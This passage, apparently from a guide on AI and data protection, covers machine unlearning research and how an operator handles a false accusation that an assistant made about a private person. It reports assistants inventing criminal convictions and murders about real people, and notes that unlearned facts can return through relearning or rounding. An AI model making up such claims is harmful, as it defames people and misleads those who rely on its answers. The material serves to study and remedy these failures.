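TOFU, a 2024 benchmark by Maini and colleagues, measures how well a model can be made to forget particular people. The researchers invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and trained small models on them. They tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and compared the results with models that had never seen those authors. None of the basic methods they tested worked well, even though the task was easier than handling a real complaint, because the researchers knew exactly which training text described each author.

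Later studies found that information often remains after a model appears to have forgotten it. Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. Accuracy on the other facts returned to 88 per cent of its original level. The facts were independent, so learning some of them should not have taught a model the rest, and the missing knowledge must still have been in the model.

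Engineers routinely round a model's internal numbers to make it cheaper to run. In a study presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects unlearned models. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21 per cent of what they were supposed to forget, which rose to 83 per cent after rounding to four bits. Unlearning had changed the numbers so slightly that rounding undid most of the change. An operator that tests the full model and then releases a rounded one could therefore bring back a detail after promising Dana that it was gone.

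A more durable method, from Lee and colleagues (2025), suppresses the information and then trains a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the suppressed one. The copy learns mainly what the suppressed model still outputs, so less of the hidden knowledge passes to it. In their experiments, the removal was about as hard to reverse as retraining without the unwanted text, and took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. That is far too much computing for one complaint, but a developer could handle many complaints together when it builds a new version.

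How much this matters depends on who can change the model. Dana's landlord can't retrain a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, so suppression may protect her from him. If anyone can download the model, he or someone more skilled could undo the unlearning, and an outside filter would not come with the download.

Like masking facts in the training text, unlearning might lead the model to make up an employer for Dana if it removes the real one but leaves her name recognizable. The engineers should therefore check that the model now abstains when asked where she works.

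Retraining from scratch on text without Dana would remove what the model had memorised about her if the developer found every copy. OpenAI's account of its unindexed training text suggests that finding them all would be difficult. Retraining would also not give Holmen the certainty that noyb wants. No newspaper had reported the invented murders, so there was presumably no article to remove, and a retrained model could make up a different story about him.

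| Remedy | What it can fix | What it can break or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name block | Stops every reply that contains the name, almost immediately | Silences true statements and affects namesakes; misses descriptions |
| Filter for a name with an accusation | Stops the accusation but leaves her job | Misses unusual wording; may stop a true report about a namesake |
| Added instruction | Makes the model abstain or search | The model may ignore it or reveal it |
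| Search | Supplies a true, current fact | Needs a reliable page about the right person; can fail or be switched off |
| Unlearning | Makes a memorised detail less likely | May damage other knowledge; the detail may return |
| Retraining | Removes memorised details from a new model | Slow and expensive; doesn't prevent invention |

### From the complaint to a remedy

Suppose Dana learns that an assistant told her landlord she has a fraud conviction. The company that offers the assistant, called the operator, may have built the model or rent it from a developer. An operator that rents the model can add filters and instructions, but only the developer can change the model itself, so their contract should settle who does what before anyone complains. The Hamburg authority likewise advises companies to clarify responsibilities before they deploy a model.

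OpenAI has a form for requesting the removal of personal data. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* predicted that it would limit the damage without solving the problem. A form is useful if it asks for the question, the answer, the date and the product. The operator should also accept these details by email, and should not require an account, since Dana may never have used the assistant.

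The operator then has to decide how much proof of identity it needs. The GDPR allows it to ask for more information when it has reasonable doubts about who is writing, but a passport scan would give it more sensitive data than the complaint contains. It helps to consider what an impostor could gain:

- If the accusation has no source, the operator can remove it without checking who complained, because nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping it.
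- If the accusation has a source, the operator should check the source. A passport would show that the writer is called Dana Ostrell, but not which Dana Ostrell has the conviction.
- If the writer wants the assistant to state a new fact, such as a professional qualification, the operator should check a register. Otherwise, people could use complaints to give themselves false credentials.
- If the writer wants a copy of the data that the operator holds, the operator needs good proof, because it might otherwise send Dana's details to a stalker.

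The operator can often confirm that a complaint comes from Dana by sending a code to her published work address and asking her to send it back. The operator should delete the code and any documents once it has finished checking.

The operator can temporarily filter out accusations against anyone called Dana Ostrell while it investigates. This may hide a true report about her namesake for a few days, but that is much less harmful than another landlord reading the false one.

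Next, the operator should try to reproduce the answer, starting with the landlord's exact question and then varying the wording and language, with search on and off. As in a release test, it takes about 300 replies to have a good chance of seeing a claim that appears once in 100. If the claim never appears, Dana may still be right, and a screenshot or saved conversation may be the only evidence left. OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT when noyb filed Holmen's complaint, but the old conversation still contained the false story.

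The investigators should keep the test replies private, because testing creates more copies of the accusation. They should also leave Dana's address and other private details out of the prompts unless the complaint is about those details.

The cause then determines the remedy.

| What the tests find | Immediate remedy | Longer-term remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a conviction from memory | An instruction to abstain, with a filter for accusations | More training on abstention about private individuals |
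| Search attaches a namesake's conviction to Dana | Keep that report out of answers about the technician | Better checks on whether two pages describe the same person |
| An old staff list gives the wrong employer | Use the laboratory's current page | Prefer recent pages, and suggest that Dana ask the site to update its list |
| The assistant gives her true home address | Withhold home addresses in every reply about a private individual | Remove people-search sites from search and training text |

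None of these requires blocking her name. An operator might reasonably block it for a few hours if a damaging claim is spreading and nothing else stops the spread, but should set a date for lifting the block. The longer-term remedies matter more for people who never complain. If the assistant invented a conviction for Dana, it has probably invented convictions for other people who don't know about them.

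### Retesting, replying and checking again

After applying the remedy, the operator repeats the original questions and adds indirect ones, such as "Should I rent to her?" and "Why did she leave her last job?" The testers should also check for new accusations, such as theft instead of fraud.

They also need to test that legitimate requests still work. The assistant should still confirm that Dana is a registered technician, describe her namesakes' public work and help a user who happens to be called Ostrell. If it now refuses these requests, the remedy is too broad.

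The GDPR also requires companies to tell recipients about a correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Holmen's complaint included this request. To find everyone who read the claim about Dana, the operator might have to search users' private conversations for her name, which would intrude on many people who have nothing to do with her. It can more easily correct or disable any public link to the conversation, and give Dana a letter she can show her landlord.

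The letter should describe what the operator found and did, and what it could not do. For example:

> "We asked the assistant about you 300 times with search off. In nine replies, it said that you had a criminal conviction. We found no source for this claim. If someone asks about your criminal record and the assistant has no reliable source, it now says that it doesn't know. After this change, none of 300 further replies contained the claim. We changed the instructions given to the model, but not the model itself, so we will test again whenever we update the model. If you see the claim again, you can reply to this letter and the same team will investigate. You can also complain to your data protection authority."

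Holmen got a standard reply that did none of this. In the letter, the operator doesn't claim that Dana has no convictions, because it hasn't checked. The letter still helps her, since the landlord can read that the operator found no source for what he was told. If the operator refuses any part of her request, it must explain why and tell her that she has the right to go to the authority and to court.

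To repeat these tests after each update, the operator has to keep a record of Dana's name and the accusation, even though it wants the assistant to stop connecting the two. The record should contain little more than the test questions, the results and Dana's contact details, and only the people who run the tests should be able to open it. Dana should be able to have the record deleted, but the operator must warn her that it could then no longer check whether the assistant repeats the accusation.

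The operator should run some of those tests with the special instruction and filter switched off. If a new model outputs "I don't know" about Dana's criminal record without them, and keeps doing so through several updates, the operator can remove both and ask her whether she still wants the operator to keep the record.
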